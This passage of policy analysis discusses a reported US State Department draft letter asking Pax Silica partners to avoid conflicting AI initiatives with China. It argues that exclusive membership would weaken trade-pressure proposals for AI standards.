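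In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the draft warns them that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The draft does not name China. The Greek trade site InfoCom relays that an anonymous American official said more plainly that countries could not have it both ways. It was unclear when officials meant to send the letter or whether they would change it first.

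Washington has a reasonable argument where members share sensitive technology or coordinate export controls, because a partner with close ties to China could pass on secrets or resell chips. The theory of rational design also favors a small club when cheating is a serious danger. These points support strict rules about chips, but they give a country that follows those rules no reason to stay out of a body that trains officials and discusses standards. Washington itself was preparing talks with Beijing on AI risks that summer.

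Exclusive membership would especially weaken proposals that rely on trade pressure. In the earlier certification example, a country was better off joining once the countries enforcing the ban bought more than 20% of its AI exports. It would adopt the standard if they bought 60%, but if the world split into two technology blocs and they bought only 10%, it would keep its lax rules. Countries that trade with both sides are also the most likely to have leverage over both, and the draft letter would make them give up their leverage over one.
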